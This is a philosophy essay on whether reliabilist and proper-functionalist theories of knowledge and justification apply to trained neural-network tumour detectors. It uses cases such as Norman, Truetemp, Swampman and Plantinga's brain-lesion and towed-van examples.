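One could argue that Norman's belief is defeated after all. An ordinary adult has plenty of evidence that nobody is clairvoyant, and both Goldman and Plantinga found it hard to imagine Norman without any. In *Norman and Truetemp Revisited Reliabilistically* (2016), Ghijsen also explains the two cases by defeat. But the tumour network has no beliefs about which powers are possible, so it can't have this kind of evidence against its detector.

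### What people say about Truetemp

The argument relies on our judgement that Norman and Truetemp don't know. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008) tested how stable that judgement is. They gave students a version of the story in which a falling rock "rewires" the brain of a man named Charles so that his temperature estimates are always right. The students rated their agreement that Charles knows it is 71 degrees, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Some first read about a chemist who has learned from a scientific journal that mixing two disinfectants makes a poisonous gas, a clear case of knowledge. Others first read about a man with a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads, a clear case of ignorance.

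Students who had just read about the chemist gave Charles lower ratings, and those who had read about the coin gave him higher ones. Swain and colleagues concluded that such unstable judgements can't serve as evidence against reliabilism. Wright (2010) found a similar pattern in two experiments with yes-or-no answers.

The effect has mostly failed to replicate. *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reports failed attempts to reproduce Swain and colleagues' result. Another team then repeated Swain and colleagues' experiment with 1,626 people, and both of Wright's experiments with 185 people in each group.

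| Experiment | Measure | Truetemp story first | After clear knowledge | After clear ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swain and colleagues | Average rating | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Replication | Average rating | 3.61 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| Wright, falling rock | Said that he knows | not reported | 40% | 55% |
| Replication | Said that he knows | 39% | 41% | 57% |
| Wright, implanted device | Said that he knows | not reported | 57% | 84% |
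| Replication | Said that he knows | 61% | 65% | 68% |

Only the replication of Wright's falling-rock experiment found a sizeable order effect, and the team suspected it was a false positive. So the judgement is probably more stable than Swain and colleagues believed.

In the replications, the version with the implanted device follows Lehrer's wording almost exactly, and 61% of the people who read it on its own said that Charles knew the temperature. They had no philosophical training, and some may have used "knows" loosely, to mean that he had the right answer. Even so, Lehrer's "surely not" also overstates how obvious it is that Charles doesn't know.

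More people also credited Charles with knowledge when a surgeon had built the device (61%) than when a rock had hit him (39%). Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large between groups of 185. People may give some weight to a designer who meant the device to be accurate, which would favour case D, where engineers chose the blood test for its accuracy. But the two stories appeared in separate experiments, and the surgeon story also states that the process is reliable, which may have prompted readers to credit Charles with knowledge.

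### Nagel on thinking and accepting

Nagel argues that Truetemp and people like him, as we naturally imagine them, do not form beliefs reliably. Truetemp's device causes him to *think of* a temperature, but he believes it only when he accepts the thought. If acceptance is part of the process that forms his belief, a reliabilist has to assess the device and the acceptance together.

Nagel draws on a distinction in psychology between automatic and controlled thinking. We recognise a friend's face automatically and would struggle to list the features that gave her away. Long division is controlled, and we are conscious of each step. People can check where a thought came from either automatically or in a controlled way. If someone asked what you had for breakfast, you would normally answer without effort, but if the police asked after a fatal poisoning, you would deliberately reconstruct the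 morning.

A strange thought with no apparent source tends to trigger the deliberate kind of check. How well that check works depends on the information available to consciousness, and Truetemp has none that bears on the temperature. Someone who accepts strange thoughts on no conscious basis will usually be mistaken. So Nagel can agree with BonJour that accepting such a thought is irresponsible, and can hold that it is irresponsible because this way of accepting thoughts is unreliable.

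A critic could object that the device doesn't make Truetemp accept strange thoughts in general, only the thoughts it produces, which are accurate. Nagel answers that the accuracy and the acceptance go together by coincidence, because the device would have made him accept its readings even if they had been too high. She compares Truetemp to Goldman's character Humperdink, who picks a problem-solving method on a whim and happens to pick a good one.

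The critic can then add a failsafe that switches the device off whenever its thermometer becomes inaccurate. Nagel replies that we wouldn't recognise this as acceptance, since acceptance as we know it works on what is conscious. This reply is less convincing, because whether we can recognise a process as acceptance doesn't affect how often it leads to the truth.

Nagel has a separate answer for cases with no stage of acceptance, as when Norman just finds himself believing that the President is in New York. BonJour argues that Norman would be irresponsible to *keep* the belief after reflecting on it, but that doesn't show that the belief was unjustified before he reflected. Nagel suggests that we confuse the two because we find it hard to imagine a mind less reflective than our own. Once we have begun to worry about Norman's grounds, we judge him as if he were worrying too.

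This weakens the evidence against Norman without providing evidence that he is justified. But it makes BonJour's criticism hard to apply to the tumour network, which has no puzzling thoughts and never had a chance to reflect.

Nagel's point about coincidence does apply to networks, because something has to determine how much the later layers rely on a detector. Suppose that half the scans show a tumour and that a network's last layer adds up the votes of several detectors, each +1 for a tumour or −1 against. Suppose also that the detectors' errors are independent and equally common in scans with and without a tumour. The last layer then gives the most accurate probabilities if it multiplies each detector's vote by ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the fraction of the time that detector is right.

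- A detector that is right 95% of the time gets a weight of ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94.
- One that is right 60% of the time gets about 0.41, and one that is right half the time gets 0.
- One that is right only 5% of the time gets −2.94, so a vote for a tumour counts against there being one.

Training against biopsies pushes the weights towards these values. So in case A it is no coincidence that the network relies on an accurate detector, since it would have learned to ignore an inaccurate one. In case D, the engineers set the connection, and training played no part. If they connected the detector without testing it, the network relies on an accurate detector only by luck, as Truetemp does. If they tested it first and would have rejected a bad one, its accuracy explains why the network relies on it, but only because the engineers selected it for accuracy.

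Case B falls in between. If the later layers use the state that tracks the patient's sex, the weight they give it depends on how much it helps to find tumours. It may help because it is accurate about sex, in which case its accuracy partly explains why they use it. If the later layers ignore it, nothing in the network corresponds to acceptance.

Case A has an advantage only in conditions like those in training. If a new scanner makes the texture detector unreliable after training, the network will keep relying on it, just as Truetemp would keep accepting the readings of a faulty device.

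### Goldman's normal worlds

Goldman shared the judgement that Truetemp and people like him lack knowledge, and he looked for ways to reconcile it with reliabilism. In *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), he proposed measuring reliability in *normal worlds*, possible worlds that fit our general beliefs about the actual world. We believe that nobody is clairvoyant, so clairvoyance is unreliable in normal worlds, and Norman's belief is unjustified however well his power works. The proposal also allows someone deceived by a demon to have justified beliefs, since vision is reliable in normal worlds even though it fails in the demon's world.

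Goldman himself recognised a serious problem with this proposal. In a world where clairvoyance exists and everyone knows from long experience that it works, people could surely be justified in relying on it, but the proposal implies that they couldn't. It also does little to explain Truetemp, since accurate thermometers are normal.

The infection signal in case D should pass easily, because reliable blood tests fit our general beliefs. Case A is harder to assess. Our general beliefs neither include nor rule out a link between a faint texture and cancer, so the detector would be reliable in some normal worlds and not in others.

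The proposal has a stranger consequence for detectors that contradict expert opinion. Suppose eye doctors once firmly believed that men's and women's retinas look the same, and that this counted among our general beliefs. A network that recognised sex from the retina would then have been unreliable in normal worlds, so its answers would have been unjustified. When the doctors read about the network's success and changed their minds, its answers would have become justified, although nothing in the network had changed. The same could happen to the detector in case B if people changed their minds about whether tissue scans reveal a patient's sex. Whether the network's own answers are justified shouldn't depend on human opinion in this way.

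### The list of approved virtues

Goldman later suggested that people judge beliefs by comparing their sources with mental lists of intellectual virtues and vices. They build these lists by observing which ways of forming beliefs tend to succeed in the actual world and which tend to fail. Seeing, hearing and remembering are listed as virtues, and wishful thinking as a vice. When people judge a particular belief, they check whether its source resembles something on either list instead of working out how reliable it is. Norman's gift resembles extrasensory perception, which many people have learned to distrust, so they judge his belief unjustified even though his gift is reliable in the story.

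*A forum for VE lucubration* (2006) objects that if reliability determines what belongs on the list of virtues, Goldman has no clear reason to leave clairvoyance off it. He could reply that people compile the list from experience of the actual world, where clairvoyance has no record of success. Truetemp is the harder case. His thoughts about the temperature lack the conscious sensations that go with perception, so they match none of the virtues, but Goldman doesn't claim that they match a vice. As Nagel points out, if they match neither, we might be expected to reach no verdict rather than a negative one.

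If the list describes how people judge, Goldman can keep reliabilism. Our reluctance to credit Truetemp with knowledge would come from a rule of thumb that works well for familiar faculties and badly for new ones. We would also expect reluctance about unusual detectors, because people aren't used to hearing "It responded to a texture that nobody can see" when they ask how someone knows. In case D, people accept that a doctor can know something from a blood test, but they may hesitate when someone has wired the result directly into a network. Case B might seem more familiar, because people often pick up facts while learning something else.

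Some philosophers might go further and use the list to settle whether a claim about justification is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one version, on which such a claim is true if the process is on the speaker's own list. A radiologist who said the network's answer wasn't justified and an engineer who said it was could then both be right, because the engineer has seen many image networks succeed and so has them on the list. This may describe how people use the word "justified", but it wouldn't help a hospital decide which of them to listen to.

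### Lyons's developmental condition

In *Perception and Basic Beliefs* (2009), Lyons accepts that Norman is a counterexample to simple reliabilism and adds a condition. Some beliefs are *basic*, which means that they can be justified without support from other beliefs. To be basic, a belief must come from what Lyons calls a *primal system*, which meets two requirements:

- its outputs do not result from a train of reasoning that the believer can introspect;
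- it develops through a combination of learning and innate constraints.

Human vision meets both. Lyons thinks BonJour's story invites us to assume that Norman's power appeared recently, perhaps after "a recent encounter with radioactive waste" or a "neurosurgical prank". If so, it doesn't come from a primal system, and his belief about the President would need support from other justified beliefs. It has no such support, so it is unjustified. Truetemp's beliefs are unjustified for the same reason, since a neurosurgeon implanted his device.

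The texture detector in case A seems to qualify. The network can't introspect any reasoning behind it, and the detector developed through learning. "Innate" could refer here to the structure a network has before training begins, since it can't mean inherited from biological parents. Engineers build many image networks, for example, to apply the same small filters to every part of a picture. If the requirement is meant to ensure that learning works within a stable starting structure, such a network meets it.

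The detector in case B has the same kind of history, so the developmental requirement doesn't separate it from case A. Lyons requires that a system learn, but not that anyone correct it on the particular fact it comes to track. This seems reasonable, as children learn to tell many things apart without being told the answer each time. Case B may still lack an output about the patient's sex that could count as a belief.

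Case D fails as described because the infection signal was added after training and the network never learned to use it. If engineers continued to train the network with the signal connected, the later layers could learn how far to rely on it. Similarly, people with cochlear implants, which send signals from a microphone to the auditory nerve, usually need time to learn to understand speech through them. Once they have learned, nobody doubts that they can know what someone said, even though a surgeon put the device there.

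*Commentary on Jack Lyons's Perception and Basic Beliefs* tests the developmental condition with Nyrmoon, who belongs to a species that is naturally clairvoyant. His power resembles human vision in the respects Lyons specifies, so Lyons's theory counts his reliable beliefs as justified. If people still found Nyrmoon's beliefs as doubtful as Norman's, the condition wouldn't explain their judgement about Norman. The commentary also questions whether scientific facts about cognitive systems can show how people make common-sense judgements about knowledge. Lyons could still be right about which beliefs are justified, but he would need a reason for his condition other than its agreement with common sense.

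*Against Inferential Reliabilism* agrees with Lyons that history matters but argues that he gives too much weight to the architecture of the mind. On this view, what matters is where our capacities for forming beliefs came from, whether or not they involve inference. Lyons's treatment of basic beliefs could miss a variant of case D in which engineers install a reliable rule of inference in a network instead of a sensor. If an untrained sensor is suspect because of its origin, an untrained rule should be too. Plantinga's case of a man whose brain lesion causes him to believe that he has a brain lesion also suggests that origins matter.

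### Perception, gift or implant

Several of these replies depend on why the system relies on a source. The table compares those reasons across the test cases, vision and the two invented believers, assuming that the network in case B uses its detector.

| Source of belief | How it arose | Whether its accuracy explains why the system relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Human vision | Evolution and learning | Largely yes |
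| Norman's clairvoyance | BonJour doesn't say | Unknown |
| Truetemp's device | A surgeon implanted it | No, the device forces him to accept its readings |
| Case A | Training against biopsies | Yes, for conditions like those in training |
| Case B | By-product of training to find tumours | Only so far as accuracy about sex helps to find tumours |
| Case D | Engineers connected it | Only if they tested it first |

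Case A resembles ordinary perception more than it resembles Norman's gift. Its closest human counterpart may be recognising a face, which is also accurate, learned and hard to explain. Case D resembles Truetemp, although engineers who tested the signal had a reason to trust it. Nagel reports John Greco's explanation that Truetemp gets the temperature right because the device is reliable, not because he is. One could similarly argue that the network in case D gets the infection right because the blood test is reliable. That is harder to argue about case A, where the detector is part of what the network learned to do.

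Whether a detector is strange to humans is a separate question from its history. Bees see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that we can't see, and if bees can know anything, this doesn't stop them from knowing where the nectar is. BonJour's objection was that the source of the belief is a mystery to the *believer*, whereas the texture in case A is a mystery to radiologists. That mystery could count against the network only if the network needed some awareness of how reliable its detector is, which internalists would require and externalists wouldn't.

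A language model that can reason about its own answers comes closer to Norman's position. Suppose it finds one answer much more probable than another but can find no reason when a user asks why. Nagel's account suggests that the answer could be in good standing when the model first gave it, and that a decision to keep the answer after finding no reasons would have to be assessed separately. That assessment would depend on whether the model tends to be more confident when it is right.

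Strangeness can also give people a good reason for caution. A radiologist who has never seen the texture detector tested, and who knows that many networks have relied on hospital markings, may be right not to act on its answer. But this concerns what she is justified in believing. Seeing the results of a thorough test would give her a reason to trust the detector without changing how reliable it is.

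## Proper function as a condition of knowledge

Lyons holds that a belief's standing depends partly on whether the system that produced it learned to do what it does. Plantinga's theory, *proper functionalism*, also goes beyond reliability. He thinks knowledge requires both a reliable process and a system that is working as it is supposed to. On his view, if a process is reliable only because something has broken, the beliefs it produces aren't knowledge.

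### The ranger and the brain lesion

Boyce and Plantinga, in *Proper Functionalism* (2012), describe an ageing forest ranger with wind chimes outside his kitchen window. When he hears them, he believes that the wind is blowing. His hearing has become too poor to pick up the chimes, though he hasn't noticed, and he sometimes hallucinates their sound. If he does so while the wind happens to be blowing, his belief is true and nothing seems wrong to him, but he doesn't know that the wind is blowing. Unlike most Gettier cases, which involve something misleading in the surroundings, this one involves a fault in the ranger himself.

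A reliabilist can explain this case without mentioning malfunction because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* notes, the hallucinations have no reliable connection with the wind. Plantinga therefore needs a case in which the malfunction itself is reliable. In his example, Sam has a brain lesion that causes many beliefs, most of them wildly false. It also causes him to believe that he has a brain lesion. He has no evidence for this, and attributes his unusual beliefs to his originality. Anyone whose lesion causes this belief is right, so the probability that the belief is true, given its cause, is 1. Yet Sam plainly doesn't know that he has a lesion. On Plantinga's account, this is because the belief results from damage, and nothing about how Sam's mind is supposed to work makes it true.

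A reliabilist could reply that the relevant process is "forming beliefs because of the lesion", which produces mostly false beliefs. But the reliabilist then needs a principled way to choose the process, which is the generality problem again. John Greco offers another explanation, that the lesion's effects are not integrated with the rest of Sam's cognitive dispositions. Defenders of Plantinga can answer that such effects may count as integrated only if they are part of the design of Sam's mind, though Greco's own criteria for integration don't mention design.

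Richard Feldman objected that proper function adds nothing to reliability. Plantinga (1993), in *Why We Need Proper Function*, replied that his vision is reliable, but if he drank too much vodka, it might make him believe that pink rats were crawling over his bed. That belief would have no warrant, even though a reliable faculty produced it. The example works against someone who assesses vision as a whole, but not against Lyons, who could treat drunken vision as a different process if alcohol changes the parameters, and the lesion case is harder for reliabilists to answer.

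Working properly is different from working as most things of that kind do. *Warrant and Proper Function* (Plantinga 1993) gives the example of the long jumper Carl Lewis, who isn't defective just because he jumps further than other people. If a nuclear disaster blinded nearly everyone, the few who could still see wouldn't have faulty eyes. So the texture detector in case A isn't malfunctioning just because radiologists have nothing like it.

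### Design plans

To say that something malfunctions, we need a standard for how it should work. Plantinga calls this standard a *design plan*, and the second chapter of *Warrant and Proper Function* describes it as a set of triples, each made up of a circumstance, the appropriate response, and the purpose of that response. For example, when the coolant in a car reaches 200°F, the thermostat should open, and the purpose is presumably to stop the engine from overheating.

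A design plan doesn't need a conscious designer. Hearts have a way they are supposed to work, and Plantinga allows at the outset that evolution alone might have provided it. He argues elsewhere that no purely naturalistic account of proper function succeeds, but Boyce and Moon point out in *An Explanationist Defense of Proper Functionalism* that he doesn't consider that argument part of his theory of knowledge.

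Design plans don't cover everything that could happen. A radio's design plan, for example, doesn't specify how the radio should behave when a steamroller runs over it. Plantinga uses the term *max plan* for a description of what a thing would do in a much wider range of circumstances, including when it is broken. The max plan includes only circumstances and responses, not purposes. If a refrigerator squawks whenever a screwdriver touches a certain wire, and its designer neither intended this nor cares about it, the squawk belongs to the max plan but not to the design plan. It is an unintended by-product, as is the thump of a heartbeat if the sound has no purpose. Plantinga treats Sam's belief about his lesion as an unintended by-product too.

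An image network produces an output for both a photograph of a cat and a screen of static, so its max plan is very large. Whether a by-product like the detector in case B belongs to its design plan depends on what functions training gives the network's parts.

### The four conditions

To a first approximation, Plantinga holds that a belief has warrant if and only if it meets four conditions:

1. *Proper function*: the faculties involved in producing the belief are working properly.
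2. *Aim at truth*: the part of the design plan that governs the production of the belief has the production of true beliefs as its purpose.
3. *A good design plan*: there is a high objective probability that a belief formed in accordance with that part of the plan, in the sort of environment the plan is for, is true.
4. *The right environment*: the believer's surroundings are sufficiently similar to those for which God, evolution or some other designer designed the faculties.

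He adds that a belief that meets these conditions has more warrant the more firmly the person holds it. Knowledge requires a true belief with enough warrant. He does not say exactly how probable truth must be or how much warrant is enough, because he thinks our ordinary concepts are vague on these points.

The second condition is needed because a mental mechanism can work properly without aiming at truth. Suppose an illness kills nine patients in ten, and human minds contain a mechanism that makes seriously ill people overconfident because confidence helps them survive. A patient who believes she will recover may have nothing wrong with her mind, but she doesn't know that she will recover, even if her belief turns out to be true. If the mechanism breaks down and she concludes that her chances of recovery are one in ten, that belief has warrant despite the malfunction, because the parts of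 her mind that aim at truth are working properly.

For the third condition, Plantinga imagines a well-meaning but incompetent angel who tries to design creatures with true beliefs and fails. The creatures work exactly as designed, but most of their beliefs are absurd. If one of those beliefs happens to be true, it still isn't knowledge.

The fourth condition, that a person's faculties must suit her environment, comes from a thought experiment. A person in perfect cognitive health wakes up on a planet where invisible elephants emit radiation that makes humans believe a trumpet is sounding nearby. An elephant passes, and she forms that belief. Even if a trumpet really is sounding nearby, in a soundproof booth, she doesn't know it, because her faculties don't suit the planet even though they are working properly.

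This condition helps with the detector whose positive answers were mostly right in a referral clinic and mostly wrong in a screening clinic. If the network was designed for the referral clinic, its design plan counts as good wherever the network is. Plantinga can still deny that a true positive answer in the screening clinic is knowledge, because the network is in the wrong environment. But both clinics scan the same kind of bodies with the same kind of scanner, and differ only in how many patients are ill. Whether they are "sufficiently similar" is much less clear than it is for the elephants' planet.

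Plantinga later qualified the second condition to deal with illusions. A straight stick looks bent in water to someone with healthy eyes in an ordinary environment. He suggests this is the result of a compromise, since a visual system that never misled us might need too large a brain. So he requires the relevant part of the design plan to aim at truth *directly*, not just to belong to the best available compromise. Suppose engineers shrink a network to fit a cheap device, accepting that it will answer "tumour" for every overexposed scan. If a patient with an overexposed scan does have a tumour, the answer is right but has no warrant.

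### The towed van

Plantinga came to accept that his original conditions were not enough for knowledge. In a case he published in 2000, he parks his Chevrolet van in a space reserved for the football coach at Notre Dame, and the coach's staff tow it away and destroy it. He doesn't know this, or that he has just won another Chevrolet van in a competition. When someone asks what he drives, he answers, "A Chevrolet van." His belief that he owns one is true by luck and isn't knowledge, even though his faculties are working properly and South Bend, Indiana, is the kind of environment they are suited to. If the staff had left his van alone, the same faculties would have produced the same belief in the same environment, and he would have known.

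Plantinga responded by distinguishing two environments. The *maxi-environment* is the general setting, with its light, air, visible objects and other people. The *mini-environment* is the detailed circumstances in which someone forms a particular belief, excluding whether the belief is true. He added the *resolution condition*, under which a belief has enough warrant for knowledge only if its mini-environment is favourable to the exercise of the faculties that produced it.

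It is hard to say what makes a mini-environment favourable. Plantinga first proposed that it must not contain any fact that the believer's faculties can't detect and that would, if added to the facts they can detect, lower the probability of the belief below some high threshold. In his version of the barn case, there are three fake barns for each real one. Given that fact, a driver who picks out a barn-like building has a 1/4 chance of looking at a real barn, so the mini-environment is unfavourable.

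Thad Botham found a counterexample. You see Paul, an only child, across the street and believe that the man is Paul. Meanwhile, Paul's uncle in London lies to a friend, saying that Paul has an identical twin who is visiting Paul. Given that the uncle has said this, it is less probable that the man you see is Paul. But surely a lie told thousands of miles away doesn't stop you from knowing that he is.

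Boyce and Plantinga therefore suggest that the undetected fact must rule out something that using the faculty *takes for granted*. Recognising Paul takes for granted that nobody nearby looks just like him, and the uncle's lie doesn't make that false. They admit that "taking for granted" is hard to define and expect someone to find another counterexample.

This condition applies to the hospital in the first section, where a faulty scanner prints the texture at random. If the texture has no other source there, a patient whose scan shows it is no more likely to have a tumour than any other patient at the hospital. The network's answer takes for granted that the scanner is working, so even a correct answer isn't knowledge. The network doesn't need a belief about scanners, since Boyce and Plantinga don't require one. But without a definition of "takes for granted", we can't tell whether the network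 also takes for granted that about half of its patients are ill. If it does, the screening clinic is unfavourable too, and we don't have to decide whether the clinic counts as a new maxi-environment.

### Bergmann and the evil demon

Michael Bergmann's theory is about justification, which he distinguishes from warrant. He drops the environmental condition. Roughly, he holds that a belief is justified if and only if it meets Plantinga's first three conditions and the subject does not take the belief to be defeated.

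One advantage of dropping the environment condition is that it helps with the *new evil demon problem*, which Lehrer and Cohen raised against reliabilism in 1983. In this thought experiment, a deceiving demon gives people the same experiences as ours, and they respond with the same beliefs. Nearly all their beliefs about the world are false, so the processes that produce them are unreliable. Many versions of reliabilism therefore imply that the beliefs are unjustified. This seems wrong, since a victim who seems to see a table is surely as reasonable as we are in believing that it is there.

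Bergmann can agree that the demon's victim is justified. If she has a design plan like ours and her faculties are working properly, her beliefs meet the first three conditions. They meet the third because such beliefs would mostly be true in the environment her design plan is for. Bergmann therefore keeps a link between justification and truth without making justification depend on the believer's actual environment. He also doesn't have to measure reliability by what people generally believe about the world, as Goldman did with his normal worlds.

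Todd Long objects that the theory still counts some victims' beliefs as unjustified. Suppose a second group is mentally just like us but forms beliefs in ways that violate its own, different design plan. For Bergmann, their beliefs are unjustified, but to Long they seem just as justified as the first group's. So whether Bergmann solves the problem depends on whether we judged the first group's beliefs justified because of their experiences, which the second group shares, or because we thought they were responding as they should.

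Bergmann's theory and Plantinga's give different results for the tumour network in the screening clinic. Suppose that the network's answers are beliefs, that it is working properly, and that it doesn't take any of those beliefs to be defeated. If its design plan is for the referral clinic and meets the first three conditions, all its positive answers are justified on Bergmann's theory, although most of them are false. This is odd if "justified" suggests that someone should act on the answer, but less odd if it means only that the network is responding to each scan as it should, given what the scan contains and what the network is for.

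Chris Tucker objects that a design plan could approve absurd inferences. He imagines someone whose plan leads him to believe Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result in mathematical logic, solely because he believes that his students hate a certain beer. Since the theorem is necessarily true, this process never produces a false belief. Bergmann can respond with an observation from the philosopher Thomas Reid. The feeling in your fingertips when you press on a table has no logical connection with the belief that the table is hard, and doesn't resemble hardness, but it justifies the belief. Bergmann's explanation is that humans are supposed to form that belief in response to that feeling.

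Reid's point helps with unusual detectors, such as one that responds to a faint texture. A radiologist may object that the texture has no apparent connection to cancer, but the feeling of touching something hard, taken alone, has no apparent connection to hardness either. The beer case is different, because the belief about the theorem would be true whatever the students thought of beer, whereas the texture separates patients with tumours from those without.

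### Graham's theory of entitlement

Bergmann's theory leaves open where a design plan comes from. Peter Graham's theory is about *entitlement*, a standing a belief can have even if the believer can't give reasons for it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him with Ruth Millikan among philosophers who explain proper function through evolution. On such an account, a visual system has the function of producing true beliefs if creatures still have it partly because it produced true beliefs in the past.

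Graham's approach therefore depends on history. A population that had always been deceived by the demon would have no past record of true beliefs, so selection could not have favoured its faculties for producing them. Bergmann could still call its members justified if a designer had made them for a different world. Training resembles selection in some respects because it strengthens whatever reduces the loss. Graham's approach may thus apply to networks more easily than one that requires a designer to have planned each part.

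### Swampman

The best-known objection to all these theories comes from a story by Donald Davidson, which Ernest Sosa turned against proper functionalism in 1993. Lightning strikes a swamp, destroys Davidson, and by chance rearranges the molecules of a dead tree into an exact replica of him. This "Swampman" carries on with Davidson's work. If he sees a tree and believes there is a tree in front of him, he seems to know it. But nobody designed him and he has no evolutionary history, so he has no design plan and can't be working properly. Sosa thinks it possible that Swampman has warranted beliefs "not long after creation if not right away".

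Plantinga doubts that a being with beliefs, such as Swampman, could appear by chance. He accepts that he can't prove it impossible, but failing to see that it is impossible doesn't amount to seeing that it is possible. He also asks why Swampman, if he is possible, couldn't arrive with a design plan. Swampman could get drunk or have a heart attack, in which case we would say that his heart was malfunctioning.

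The second reply is risky because if a creature can have a design plan without a designer or a history of selection, it is hard to say how proper functionalism differs from reliabilism. Boyce and Moon credit this dilemma to James Taylor. We could also ask why Sam's lesion doesn't happen to give him a new design plan, under which his belief about the lesion would be the product of proper function.

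Graham, like Plantinga, doubts that Swampman is possible, though for different reasons. He has suggested that if Swampman is possible, Swampman might come to function properly without natural selection or intentional design. Bergmann argues instead that we credit Swampman's beliefs with a good standing only if we think they fit his experiences, and that we think they fit only if we see him as functioning properly. It isn't clear that everyone reacts this way. Someone might think that "there is a tree" fits Swampman's experience simply because such experiences usually come from trees.

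Boyce and Plantinga deny that Swampman has knowledge. When an ordinary person sees a tree, we assume that she is responding as humans are supposed to. Swampman isn't supposed to respond in any particular way, so Boyce and Plantinga regard his true beliefs as accidental, like the beliefs in Gettier's cases.

Boyce and Moon, in *In Defense of Proper Functionalism*, try to undermine the judgement. They think it rests on the principle that if one creature's belief has warrant, and another creature comes to hold the same belief in the same way in a relevantly similar environment, then the second creature's belief has warrant too. They argue that innate knowledge provides counterexamples. In an example modelled on theirs, a human baby sees a ball roll behind a screen and believes, without having learned to, that it is still there. Now imagine a species from a world where hidden objects usually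 vanish, whose babies normally believe that the ball has gone. One of these babies is on Earth and, because of a malfunction, believes that the ball is still there. The two babies have formed the same belief in the same way and in the same environment, but Boyce and Moon would say that only the human baby knows that the ball is there.

Few people will have a firm judgement about the second baby, and a reliabilist could say that it knows too, since its way of forming beliefs works on Earth. Even if the principle is false, that removes only one reason for thinking that Swampman has knowledge and doesn't show that he has none.

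### Improvements by accident

Some cases are harder to dismiss as impossible. William Hasker imagines Geoffrey, who is blind because of a random mutation. The part of his brain that would have handled vision detects magnetic fields instead, and he uses this sense to find his way around his neighbourhood. Hasker judges that Geoffrey knows where he is, even though his brain isn't following the human design plan.

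Plantinga replies that the mutation might have given Geoffrey a new design plan, as mutations presumably have for other creatures. If it didn't, he says, Geoffrey is like a radio that works better after a small rock falls on it. The radio does what it is for, but not in the way its designer planned. Plantinga concludes that Geoffrey's beliefs have warrant in an extended sense but not in the strict one. This is a substantial concession, because it means an unplanned mechanism can give someone at least something like knowledge.

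In a case from Jeff Tolly, hard knocks to the eye sockets leave Liz able to distinguish twice as many shades of colour as anyone else. Boyce and Moon are inclined to say that she knows which shades she sees, and they consider the case more persuasive than Swampman because it is clearly possible.

Their own version of proper functionalism allows for knowledge despite some malfunctions. Suppose a drug stops your eyelids from closing as you fall asleep, so you see a clock and believe it is midnight. You know the time, although you wouldn't have seen the clock if your eyelids had worked properly. They propose that knowledge depends on whether the proper function of some truth-aimed faculty explains why you ended up with a true belief. If it doesn't, the belief is true by coincidence, just as two people meet at a market by coincidence when nothing explains why both are there at once.

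### Two networks with the same weights

Neural networks allow a cleaner version of Swampman. Suppose a hospital trains a network to identify tumours, using biopsy results as the standard. Elsewhere, a program fills an untrained network of the same shape with random weights that happen to match the trained network's exactly. Even if each network had only 100 weights of 8 bits each, the chance of a match would be 1 in 2⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 7 × 10²⁴⁰. This will never happen, but it is possible, so Plantinga can't reply that such a network couldn't exist. He could doubt that the random network has beliefs, but the same doubt would apply to the trained one, unless what a state is about depends on its history of selection.

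Both networks receive the same scan, both answer "tumour", and the patient has one. If we assume that both answers are beliefs, process reliabilism treats them alike, because the same process in the same setting has the same success rate. The safety condition also treats them alike if we hold the weights fixed. But if we count the random draw of weights as part of the second network's method, that network could very easily have answered wrongly, because almost any other draw would have produced nonsense.

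For a proper functionalist who requires selection or design, only the trained network can know. Boyce and Moon's idea of coincidence gives the best reason for this. Both networks were right about this patient because the tumour altered the tissue and their detectors responded to the texture. But the trained network has a detector that responds to tumours because training favoured accurate answers, while the random network has one only by luck.

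A reliabilist will say that only the first explanation matters. But Sam's lesion also explains why his belief about it is true, and he still doesn't know. This supports the proper functionalist, though not conclusively, because the lesion also gives Sam many false beliefs, while the random network's answers are nearly all correct. Those false beliefs may be part of why we are reluctant to say that Sam knows.

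The difference seems to shrink as the random network is used. Suppose the hospital runs it on a thousand patients, compares its answers with biopsies, and keeps it because they agree. Its weights haven't changed, but its accuracy now explains why it is still in use, much as a useful mutation survives because of what it does. That fits Sosa's suggestion that Swampman might acquire warrant soon after his creation. If the two networks ever differed in knowledge, then, people could discover the difference only from records of how each came to be used, not from the weights.

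### Intention without a design plan

Gellman (2014), in *Plantinga-Warrant and Reliabilist Warrant*, argues that at least sometimes the intention that a faculty be reliable is enough for warrant, together with Plantinga's other conditions, even if the faculty follows no design plan. In his first example, a designer builds a faculty to give creatures true beliefs of a certain type. Three accidents permanently alter its workings but together leave it just as reliable. The designer discovers this and decides to leave the faculty alone. Gellman thinks the beliefs it then produces have warrant.

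Since one could say that she has adopted a new design plan, Gellman changes the story so that she never notices. She sees that the faculty produces the results she wanted and keeps using it. In a third story, someone builds a mechanism to produce one kind of belief, but it reliably produces another kind. A second person, who has been looking for just such a mechanism, steals and uses it. The thief designed nothing, and the mechanism doesn't work as its maker planned, but Gellman thinks the resulting beliefs have warrant.

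His proposal suits neural networks, whose engineers rarely plan the inner workings. The network in case A would lack warrant if someone had to have specified in advance how it works, but if the engineers' intention is enough, nobody needs to have planned for the texture.

Intention alone looks too weak, though. Someone could want an untested network to find tumours and be lucky enough that it does, but their wish wouldn't explain why the network was accurate. In each of Gellman's stories, the person in charge has seen what the mechanism does, and would presumably stop using it if it failed. This suggests that what matters is whether someone keeps the mechanism because it gets the right results. The engineers in case D meet that standard only if they tested the signal before relying on it.

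## What a trained detector is for

On Plantinga's theory, a detector can give a network knowledge only if it works as it is supposed to. Nobody planned the texture detector in case A, so it isn't obvious what it is supposed to do. Its function might come from the training that shaped it, from the network designers' intentions, or from how people use the network now. These often give the same function, but they can differ in case C, where developers may want true answers while training rewards answers that raters believe.

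### Training as selection

A component has an *etiological function* if it exists, or has survived, because of an effect that it or its ancestors had. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept our ancestors alive, which is part of why we have hearts.

*Teleosemantics* uses such functions to explain what internal states represent. In a standard example, some activity in the brains of ancestral frogs helped them to reproduce by carrying information about flies. The same activity in today's frogs therefore has the function of carrying information about flies, and so represents flies. If a pellet sets it off, the frog has misrepresented the pellet as a fly. Correlation alone couldn't explain why this is a mistake, because the activity correlates with pellets too.

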